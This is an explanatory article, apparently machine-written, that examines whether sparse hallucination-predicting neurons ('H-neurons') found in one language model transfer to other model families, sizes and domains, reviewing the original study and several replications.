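# Do sparse neuron-level fixes for hallucination transfer across model families and scales?

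## Neurons, hallucinations and four meanings of transfer

A hallucination, in a large language model, is a fluent answer that is factually wrong or made up. Developers mostly try to reduce hallucinations by changing the training or by supplying documents for the model to draw on. Newer work looks for the source of hallucinations in individual neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, and that turning those neurons up or down changes its behaviour. This suggests a sparse neuron-level fix that weakens those few neurons and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

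Companies train their own models from scratch in several sizes, and thousands of other developers fine-tune them. Whether a fix found in one model is useful in another depends on what counts as "the same" fix there, which depends on what a neuron is.

### The gated feed-forward layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as a running sum to which every layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then the output of a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

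The neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward block. In a gated block, the usual kind today, each neuron takes two readings of the incoming stream *x*. A matrix *G*, the gate projection, gives one number per neuron, and a matrix *U*, the up projection, gives another. The gate number passes through a smooth curve called Swish, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The product of the two numbers is the neuron's activation. A third matrix *D*, the down projection, holds one fixed output vector per neuron. The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

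output = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

Here σ is the curve and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives a single neuron's contribution as σ(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*) × *d*, where *g*, *u* and *d* are that neuron's gate, up and output vectors. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, reports that the Swish version is the most widely adopted and that Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral use it. Google's Gemma models use a slightly different curve.

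Scaling a neuron's activation changes how far the neuron pushes the stream, but not the line along which it pushes. For example, suppose the stream is three numbers, *x* = (1, 0, 2), and a neuron's gate and up readings are both 2. Swish turns the gate reading into 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. If the neuron's output vector is (1, −0.5, 0), it adds (3.52, −1.76, 0), and the stream becomes (4.52, −1.76, 2). With the activation halved, the neuron adds (1.76, −0.88, 0). With the activation set to zero, the stream stays at (1, 0, 2). With it tripled, the neuron adds (10.57, −5.28, 0), which is much larger than the original stream. Gao and colleagues used factors from 0 to 3.

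The sign of the push is less predictable. Because the up reading can be negative, a gated neuron may subtract its output vector as well as add it. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector represents the word "again". Judging by its weights, the neuron should mostly add that vector, yet in 67.7% of cases the gate was open and the up reading was negative, so it subtracted the vector. "Turning a neuron down" therefore weakens both the adding and the subtracting, and a study that measures only average behaviour can miss one of these effects.

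### Probes, features, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. To build one for hallucination, researchers record activations while the model answers questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a weight to every neuron. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, leaving a short list of neurons. These neurons predict errors but do not necessarily cause them.

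For some years, most interpretability research avoided single neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, and a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several. Researchers commonly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and ideally it stands for one concept. SAEs require extra training, and the rewritten activations never quite equal the originals.

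The case for neurons has since improved. On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, as compact a description as SAE features gave. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on every pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If facts are that spread out, a handful of neurons is unlikely to hold the missing knowledge, and a sparse fix would have to act on something more general, such as the model's tendency to answer at all.

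Ablation intervenes on a neuron instead of using it to make predictions. It sets the neuron's activation to zero while the model runs. A gentler variant, mean ablation, sets the activation to its average over a body of text. Arora and colleagues prefer mean ablation in their main tests because later layers may seldom receive a zero from that neuron in normal use. Some of the damage after zero ablation can therefore come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the neuron's function.

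Steering adds a chosen vector directly to the residual stream, which is similar to what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its one fixed vector only as far as the context activates it. Ordinary steering adds its vector whatever the context. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website devoted mainly to Qwen3-8B, shows how much this difference matters. It added or subtracted each neuron's output vector, one neuron at a time, at up to 1.25 times the typical size of the stream, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. One reply claimed to be a smallpox virus, but that doesn't show that Qwen3-8B has a smallpox neuron. A hard enough push along many directions changes behaviour, so a change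 in behaviour is weak evidence about what a neuron normally does unless pushing random neurons equally hard fails to produce it.

### Kinds of hallucination, and the problem of refusals

Studies use "hallucination" for at least three failures. In failed recall, the fact exists and probably appeared in training, but the model gets it wrong, for example by giving the wrong year or author. In fabrication, there is no fact to recall. Gao and colleagues asked models who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine they had invented, so any confident answer was a hallucination. In contradiction, the model's answer conflicts with a supplied text, as when a contract in the prompt gives 30 days' notice and the model's summary says 60. Memory hardly matters in this case because the right answer is in the prompt.

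The same neurons may not serve all three, and a fix for one could make another worse. Gao and colleagues also gave models prompts that contained false statements, and counted it as a failure when a model went along with them. A change that made a model stick more closely to its prompt would help with the contract but make the model do worse on that test.

Refusals complicate the scoring. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so a refusal and a wrong answer cost the same. Consider a model that faces 100 questions, before and after two imaginary fixes:

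| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Fix A | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% |
| Fix B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% |

Fix A removes three quarters of the hallucinations but loses five correct answers, while Fix B only damages the model. Both have the same accuracy. The hallucination count alone is also misleading, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Evaluating a fix therefore requires all three columns.

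Detection studies face the same choice when they label their data. Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that a model got right ten times out of ten or wrong ten times out of ten, and kept refusals out of the wrong group. But *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, so a detector can get credit for spotting refusals, which is probably easier than spotting errors.

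Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Suppose three hallucinated answers get suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers get 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no cut-off between "suspicious" and "fine", which is why Gao and colleagues switched to it when they moved detectors between a fine-tuned model and its base version, where the typical size of activations shifts. But a deployed detector needs a cut-off, and a good AUROC on a new model is not enough to choose one.

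### Why neuron numbers mean nothing in another model

Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer, say layer 10, neuron 4,112. The position is arbitrary. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, state the general rule: one can reorder a layer's hidden units, and the matching weights on either side, without changing what the network computes. For a gated layer the argument takes one line. Let *P* be a matrix that shuffles the neurons. Replace *G* with *PG*, *U* with *PU* and *D* with *DP*ᵀ, where *P*ᵀ undoes the shuffle. The curve and the entry-by-entry product treat every neuron alike, so

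*DP*ᵀ(σ(*PGx*) ⊙ *PUx*) = *DP*ᵀ*P*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order does not affect the result. A layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, so the number of equivalent orderings has nearly 45,000 digits.

Training does not favor any one of them, because it starts from random weights and the standard update rules treat all positions alike. Where a given function ends up therefore depends on the random starting weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether two models are related by descent. They paired the neurons of the two models by the similarity of their weights or activations, then checked whether paired neurons had the same position numbers. Among 21 models built to the Llama-7B design, the numbers lined up in all 69 related pairs, even for a model that its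 developers had trained on 750 billion further tokens. In unrelated pairs the agreement was no better than chance. The most telling case is a pair of OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, with the same design and the same data but different starting weights and data order. At every checkpoint, up to 18 billion tokens, the numbering of one model could not be predicted from the numbering of the other.

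This result concerns neuron indices, so it leaves open whether neuron 4,112 in one model has a counterpart at a different index in the other.

Neurons are even harder to match between models with different designs. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and the Llama-7B design has 32, so some neuron addresses in Qwen3-8B do not exist in the Llama design. Residual streams can also differ in length, and then an output vector from one model will not fit into the other. Models of different sizes within a family may be related. Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its developers had cut down to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A match between two such models is therefore weaker evidence of a general law than a match between unrelated models.

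All this limits the use of Jaccard similarity, the standard measure of overlap, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two searches select 30 neurons each and 10 appear in both, the similarity is 10/50, or 0.2. That overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 30 from the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B would share about 0.002 neurons on average. The measure is informative within a lineage (a base model and the models fine-tuned from it), but separately trained models need their neurons matched first, because the same index in two such models doesn't identify corresponding neurons.

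### Four things "transfer" can mean

*Method transfer* means that the same search, run from scratch, finds useful neurons in another model. Gao and colleagues did this by running one procedure on six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with a separate probe and list of neurons for each model. Success shows that the procedure is general, but the lists may have nothing in common.

*Neuron transfer* is the stronger claim that the same neuron, or a matching one, plays the same part in another model. Gao and colleagues tested the easy version by taking probes trained on fine-tuned models and applying them unchanged to the base models, where the neurons keep the same numbering. For separately trained models, researchers must first pair neurons by what they do, and neurons with such partners are called universal neurons. Even a good match doesn't guarantee that a fix will transfer,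 because two neurons can fire on the same text while later layers use their signals differently. Turning down one neuron can then fix a fault while turning down its partner has no effect.

In *mapped transfer*, a learned translation carries a probe or steering vector from one model's activation space into another's. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the hidden states of Gemma-2B to those of Gemma-9B. When they used it to transfer a steering vector that makes the small model write about dogs, the large model wrote about dogs too. Their hypothesis covers models that share a tokenizer and training data, unlike those of rival companies. Some translation seems necessary. When Deng and colleagues trained a hallucination detector on one model's raw hidden states and tested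 it on another's, the AUROC across five pairs of models was between 0.47 and 0.52, about chance level.

The last meaning, *reading another model's text*, requires no access to the other model's internals. Suppose a bank buys answers from a closed model. It can feed each question and answer into an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, record the open model's activations, and apply a probe trained on that open model. The closed model can have any architecture. But the probe's output depends on how the open model processes the text, so the probe may flag a true statement that a small open model never learned. The bank also cannot turn down any neuron in the closed model.

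The kind of transfer an industry-wide fix needs depends on the form of the fix. A published list of neurons and scaling factors, applied to every model, needs neuron transfer between separately trained models and evidence that turning down the matched neurons has the same effect in each. A shared steering vector needs mapped transfer and, for every pair of models, access to the activations of both. A shared monitor needs only the models' text, but it can only flag problems, not fix them. The least demanding option is a recipe that each developer runs on its own models, which needs only method transfer. Both parts of the method must transfer: the search has to find predictive neurons in each new model, and turning them down has to reduce wrong answers there without a matching loss of correct ones.

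## The original study: one method run on six models

Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran their search on six open-weight models: Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The developers had tuned all six models to follow instructions. The search uses a model's answers to trivia questions to pick out a short list of neurons, which Gao and colleagues named H-neurons. Several steps involve choices that affect how the list should be interpreted.

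### Ten answers to every question

The questions come from TriviaQA, a public collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its word choice so the answers can differ. Gao and colleagues keep only the questions that the model gets right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and they collect 1,000 of each.

This filter removes lucky guesses. If a model chooses between two painters and names the right one half the time, a single answer is weak evidence of what it knows. But the filter probably also leaves mostly well-known subjects among the questions a model always gets right, and mostly obscure ones among those it always gets wrong. A neuron that responds to obscure names would then predict errors well, even if it played no part in making up the answer. The questions with mixed results, which the training set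 leaves out, could test this. When a model gets the same question right five times and wrong five times, the subject is equally obscure in both groups of answers, so obscurity can't explain a difference between them.

Ten wrong answers can also mean that the model learned something false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt. By this definition, a model that repeats a wrong date from its training text is inaccurate but isn't hallucinating. The always-wrong group probably contains both learned errors and inventions, and each may involve different neurons.

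Gao and colleagues next use GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that carry the answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, only "Sydney" is wrong, and the rest of the sentence would be the same in a correct answer. They report in the notes to their code that training the detector on these words alone makes it more accurate than training it on the whole response.

### The CETT score

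A neuron's activation is a poor measure of its effect, because a neuron with a large activation may have a very short output vector. Gao and colleagues therefore use a score called CETT, which compares the length of what one neuron adds with the length of what its whole layer adds. For neuron *j* at one token,

CETT*ⱼ* = ‖*aⱼdⱼ*‖ / ‖*y*‖ = |*aⱼ*| × ‖*dⱼ*‖ / ‖*y*‖

Here *aⱼ* is the neuron's activation, *dⱼ* is its output vector, *y* is the output of the whole feed-forward layer, and double bars mean a vector's length. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) use the second form, which takes less computation because the length of *dⱼ* never changes.

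Consider a layer with three neurons and a residual stream of two numbers:

| | Activation | Output vector | What it adds | Length | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Neuron B | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 4 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Neuron C | −1 | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Whole layer | | | (0, 4) | 4 | |

A high CETT score means that a neuron's output is large compared with the layer's net output, so two neurons that cancel each other out can both have high scores. Gao and colleagues describe CETT as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron, but the three scores here add up to 2.5 rather than 1 because A and C cancel each other out.

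CETT also ignores the direction of a neuron's contribution. If B's activation were −2, the layer's output would be (0, −4), but B's score would still be 1. Gated neurons, like the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, can either add or subtract their vectors. If a neuron added its vector when the model was right and subtracted it equally strongly when the model was wrong, its sign would perfectly predict errors. But its CETT score could be the same in both cases, and then the search would miss it.

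Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the score in *ReLU² Wins* as "cumulative errors of tail truncation" (CETT), a measure for groups of neurons. They used it to find out how many weak neurons a model could skip to save computing time. In LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest 70% of neurons together had a CETT of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) also uses the name CETT, but its formula leaves out the division by the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons' outputs grow with depth, so leaving out the division favors neurons in later layers.

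For each response, Gao and colleagues compute two averages of a neuron's scores, one over the answer tokens and one over all other tokens. If neuron A scores 0.75 and 0.25 on the two answer tokens and 0.1 on every other token, its averages are 0.5 and 0.1. Real scores are usually far smaller, since a layer of Mistral-7B has 14,336 neurons.

### From 458,752 scores to a short list

Mistral-7B has 32 such layers, or 458,752 neurons, so each response produces two lists of 458,752 averages, and the 2,000 responses produce 4,000 lists. A classifier learns to pick out the 1,000 lists that come from the answer tokens of wrong answers. The other 3,000 come from the answer tokens of right answers and from the remaining tokens of all 2,000 responses. They are meant to keep the classifier from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a response with a wrong answer.

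The paper's text describes the labels as above, but its printed formula gives the label 1 to the answer tokens of *faithful* responses and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. An earlier sentence in the methods section also describes the target neurons as more active on faithful outputs. Anyone who followed the formula would find neurons that signal correct answers, and turning those down would be the opposite of the intended fix. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because in the notes to the code Gao and colleagues set hallucinated answer tokens against everything else, as in the text.

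The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's average score *xⱼ* by a weight *θⱼ*, adds up the results, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of hallucination, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Training looks for the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ(|*θ*₁| + |*θ*₂| + … )

The second term is called an L1 penalty. It charges for every bit of weight, so a neuron that barely improves the predictions gets a weight of exactly zero. The larger λ is, the shorter the list. Gao and colleagues then keep the neurons with positive weights, meaning that a higher score makes a hallucination more likely. (In one place they define H-neurons as all those with non-zero weights, which would include neurons that signal correct answers. Their code notes recommend scaling only the positive ones.)

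The L1 penalty has a known weakness when neurons carry overlapping information. Suppose two neurons always have the same score and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether one neuron gets all the weight or the two split it evenly, so a tiny chance variation in the data can determine which neuron makes the list. The more common L2 penalty adds up squared weights. It is 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 2 if they split it evenly, so L2 keeps both neurons.

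Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, ran an adapted version of the search on Gemma-3-4B with three sets of questions. Of the 22 neurons it selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it left out. When they repeated the search on random resamples of the same training data, the lists of selected neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the question set. On TriviaQA, only one of the ten selected neurons was among the ten with the largest weights under an L2 penalty. The search therefore finds one possible set of predictive neurons, and a slightly different sample of questions would have produced a partly different set.

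Chen and colleagues used a stricter selection in their study of invented citations in Qwen2.5-32B. They combined the two penalties, ran the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole process, no neuron passed. This check is valuable when there are over a hundred times as many neurons as training examples, because some neurons will match the labels by chance. Good results on new questions show that the list works as a whole, but individual neurons could still be on it by chance.

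Finally, Gao and colleagues chose λ for each model by trying a range of values and taking the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on unseen questions and the model's own performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance keeps out neurons that the model needs for ordinary work. But because this step already favors neurons that can be suppressed with little damage on TriviaQA, a later finding of little damage on TriviaQA would not be independent evidence that suppressing them is harmless.

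The number of neurons on the list can depend on small differences in that sum. Suppose a weak penalty selects 150 neurons and a strong penalty selects 10. The 150 neurons give a detection accuracy of 79% and a TriviaQA score of 66% when suppressed, and the 10 neurons give 76% and 70%. The sums are 145 and 146, so the search returns the 10 neurons. If the second TriviaQA score had been two points lower, the search would have returned the 150.

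### Detection in six models

Gao and colleagues trained each model's classifier on TriviaQA only, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last set asks about invented things such as the medicine "volor pri octacap". For testing, they took one answer per question, without the ten-out-of-ten filter, and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy with H-neurons, then with random neurons.

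| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | **43.1** / 50.6 |
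| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, the H-neurons scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 7.4 to 19.9 points. The BioASQ results are the most impressive, because a classifier trained only on general trivia averaged 71% on biomedical questions. The search works in three families of models, which is good evidence that the method transfers.

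Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons "generalize effectively across different models". The table supports this only in the sense that the same search succeeds when repeated on other models. It is not evidence for any stronger kind of transfer, because the study carries nothing over from one model to another.

The accuracies are also less useful than they look, because in real use wrong answers don't make up half of the total. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 80 wrong ones and 180 correct ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are false.

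The one clear failure is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities. Its H-neurons scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and the 50% expected from guessing, although Gao and colleagues describe an advantage over random neurons in every model and setting. A threshold set too high can't explain this on its own, because a detector that flagged almost nothing would still score about 50%. To score 43.1%, it must flag faithful answers more often than hallucinated ones. This could still be chance, as the researchers give neither error bars nor the number of test questions with these results. Guessing could plausibly produce 43.1% on 100 questions, but it would be very unlikely to on 1,000, and a score that low would then mean the detector's signal was reversed. The larger Llama model scored 96.7% on the same test, so the problem does not affect the whole family.

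The high scores in that column are also hard to interpret. A balanced test needs faithful answers as well as hallucinated ones, and it isn't obvious what a faithful answer about a non-existent medicine would be. Gao and colleagues cite HalluLens for this test, in which Bang and colleagues treat declining to answer as the right response. If Gao and colleagues did the same, the detector only had to distinguish "I don't know of any such medicine" from a confident invention, which is much easier than distinguishing a right date from a wrong one. They don't explain how they labelled the faithful answers, or which words count as the answer in a refusal. Random neurons scored 80.9% in Mistral-7B, which suggests that the test was easy, at least for that model. But because the training data contained no refusals, a detector could also badly misclassify them, which might be what happened in Llama-3.1-8B.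 The lower scores on real questions are therefore better evidence that the method detects factual errors.

Random neurons are a weak comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons in LLaMA-2 7B add very little at any given token, so a random draw contains mostly neurons that contribute little. Beating them shows that the search is better than picking blindly, but not that the selected neurons are special among active neurons. A fairer control would draw neurons from the same layers with similar average CETT scores. A stricter test would remove the H-neurons from the data and run the search again. If the second list detected errors as well as the first, the model would contain many interchangeable sets.

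Information about whether an answer is wrong seems to be spread widely through the network. Random neurons beat 50% in all 24 tests, and in Llama-3.3-70B a couple of dozen of them, out of more than two million, reached 68.4% on TriviaQA. The search collects an efficient sample of this information. According to the code notes, switching to an L2 penalty, which can use every neuron, typically gains 1–3%, so a few neurons are nearly enough for detection.

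### About 160 neurons in one model, about 9 in another

Gao and colleagues report the size of each list as a share of all neurons. Multiplying that share by the number of feed-forward neurons in each model's published design gives approximate counts. The shares are rounded to two decimal places, so the table also shows the range of counts consistent with each share.

| Model | Neurons in the model | Share selected (per thousand) | Approximate count | Range | TriviaQA accuracy |
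|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 | 7–11 | 70.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 | 7–19 | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 | 12–34 | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 | 34–36 | 76.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 0.35 | 161 | 159–162 | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 | 234–246 | 83.6% |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B make the cleanest comparison because both have 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. The same search selected about 160 neurons in Mistral-7B and about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of a factor of about 17. If all language models contained the same small hallucination circuit, we would expect the two counts to be much closer.

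The accuracies don't fit well with the idea that hallucination comes from a few neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and from many in Mistral-7B. If the fault were concentrated in Llama's nine neurons, it should be easy to detect from those nine, but Llama has the lowest accuracy of the six models on every test. The search may have missed most of the signal in Llama. The small number of neurons doesn't by itself explain the low accuracy, since about 13 neurons in Mistral-Small-24B gave 81.0% on TriviaQA, more than the roughly 160 in Mistral-7B. Across the six models, the number of neurons is only weakly related to accuracy.

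The number of neurons found also changes when the model stays the same. Vaddi and Vaddi ran a similar search on several small models, first with direct answers and then with an instruction to think step by step. On general-knowledge questions, the step-by-step instruction lowered the count from 131 to 55 in Nvidia's Nemotron-4B and raised it from 71 to 171 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In Gemma-3-4B, Cavus and colleagues found 9 neurons on TriviaQA in one run and 10 in another, compared with the roughly 35 implied by the share Gao and colleagues reported. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and probably had fewer training examples, either of which could lower the count.

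So changes of set-up alone can shift the count by a factor of two to four. The difference between Mistral and Llama is larger, a factor of 17, but Gao and colleagues also tuned the penalty separately for each model, partly on a score unrelated to detection. The difference could therefore come from the models, the tuning, or both. It is evidence against the idea that every model contains one standard set of hallucination neurons, but it can't show that the underlying mechanisms differ. Two models might share a mechanism that is spread over many overlapping neurons in one model and over few in the other.

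Finding short lists of neurons in all six models is not evidence that the models share a mechanism. A strong L1 penalty returns a short list from almost any data, so the sparsity comes partly from the method. The real finding is that these short lists predict well on new questions, which the penalty cannot guarantee.

A better comparison would fix the number of neurons instead of setting it through tuning. It would measure detection accuracy in each model with the best 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, and with all of them. If ten neurons captured nearly all the available signal in Llama-3.1-8B but only half of it in Mistral-7B, the signal would be more concentrated in Llama. If the curves had the same shape, the gap between 9 and 160 neurons would be a result of the tuning. Neither result would show whether the neurons have the same function in both models, because a classifier's accuracy depends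 only on how well the neurons' scores track errors.

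## Repeat studies: does detection hold in other models and subjects?

Gao and colleagues trained every detector on trivia and tested it on other short factual questions. Later groups have run similar searches in more model families and tried detectors on law, finance, medicine, code and bibliographies. The search nearly always finds neurons that predict errors on the kind of question used in training. But a detector trained on one kind of question often fails on another, and repeating the search in the same model gives a partly different list of neurons.

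### Five models and six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Nemotron-4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model 1,000 questions in each of six domains and marked the answers right or wrong. They then trained a separate sparse classifier for each domain and tested every classifier on all six. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models, with training domains in rows and test domains in columns.

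| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
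| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers average 0.783 within a domain, which is good evidence that the method transfers, since three of the five models come from families that Gao and colleagues did not test. Across domains they average 0.563, not far above guessing. The gap appears in every model, ranging from 0.160 in Llama to 0.294 in Phi. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons, but they infer this from the classifiers' failure across domains and do not compare the lists of neurons directly.

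The averages are more reliable than the individual scores behind them. Llama's moral test had only 26 answers. The classifier trained on moral questions scored 0.805 on it, with a 95% interval from 0.544 to 0.935, and the classifier trained on trivia scored higher, at 0.876. Vaddi and Vaddi report the within-domain scores again in a robustness check, and some of them change a lot. Llama's financial score is 0.890 in one table and 0.662 in the other, but the two averages over all 30 pairs of model and domain are close, at 0.783 and 0.793.

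### Wrong answers that are not hallucinations

The model answers in its own words only in the general domain, TriviaQA. In the legal set it picks one of five statements of what a court decided, and in the science set it picks one of four answers to a school question. In the other three sets it classifies text, deciding whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral (financial), whether an act is wrong (moral), or whether a program has a security flaw (code). A model that labels a gloomy sentence "neutral" hasn't made up a fact. The drop from 0.861 on trivia to 0.510 on code therefore partly measures the difference between recalling facts and classifying text.

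Answer format may also explain the best transfers, which are between law and science. They average about 0.71 across the two directions, and in Mistral-7B they reach 0.873 and 0.845. Law and science are the only two sets in which the model chooses from a list of written-out answers, so a neuron that responds to uncertainty between options would work for both, whatever the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that the transfers are strong because both subjects need structured reasoning.

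Some classifiers score well below chance when tested on another domain. In Nemotron, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, and in Phi the legal classifier scored 0.256 on them. The tests used 66 and 192 answers, so bad luck is unlikely to explain these scores. Vaddi and Vaddi read them as evidence of opposed mechanisms, in which neurons that signal errors in one domain signal correct answers in another.

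A bias towards "yes" or "no" could produce the same result. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 programs is flawed, and half of them are. It says "yes" to all 50 flawed programs and to 30 sound ones, so all its mistakes are "yes" answers. It is then asked whether each of 100 acts is wrong, and half of them are. It says "yes" to 20 of the wrong acts and none of the acceptable ones, so all its mistakes are "no" answers. A detector that registers only whether the model said "yes" would score 0.64 on the code and 0.36 on the moral questions, even though it contains no information about hallucination.

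Studies of true and false statements have found similar reversals. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier trained only on the wording of "X is larger than Y" sentences, with no access to a model, had zero accuracy on "smaller than" sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes of layers 4 to 10, trained on simple facts, had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of those facts, while probes of the middle layers handled both. A score far below chance can therefore come from the wording of the statements or from probing too early a layer.

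Vaddi and Vaddi also changed the scoring formula. They don't divide by the layer's output, and they keep the sign of the activation, which Gao and colleagues discard. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared the original CETT with a cruder score, the gate value after the activation function, in four models on medical questions. The best AUROCs under the two scores differed by at most about 0.005, but the top 50 neurons under each had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.01 to 0.04. The change in formula therefore probably had little effect on Vaddi and Vaddi's within-domain results. It could have affected transfer, because the typical size of a layer's output may differ between a one-line trivia question and a long legal passage.

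### A closer repeat on Gemma

Cavus and colleagues stayed closer to the original design, using open-ended factual questions and the same ten-answer filter. They tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. With a separate probe for each set of questions, Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

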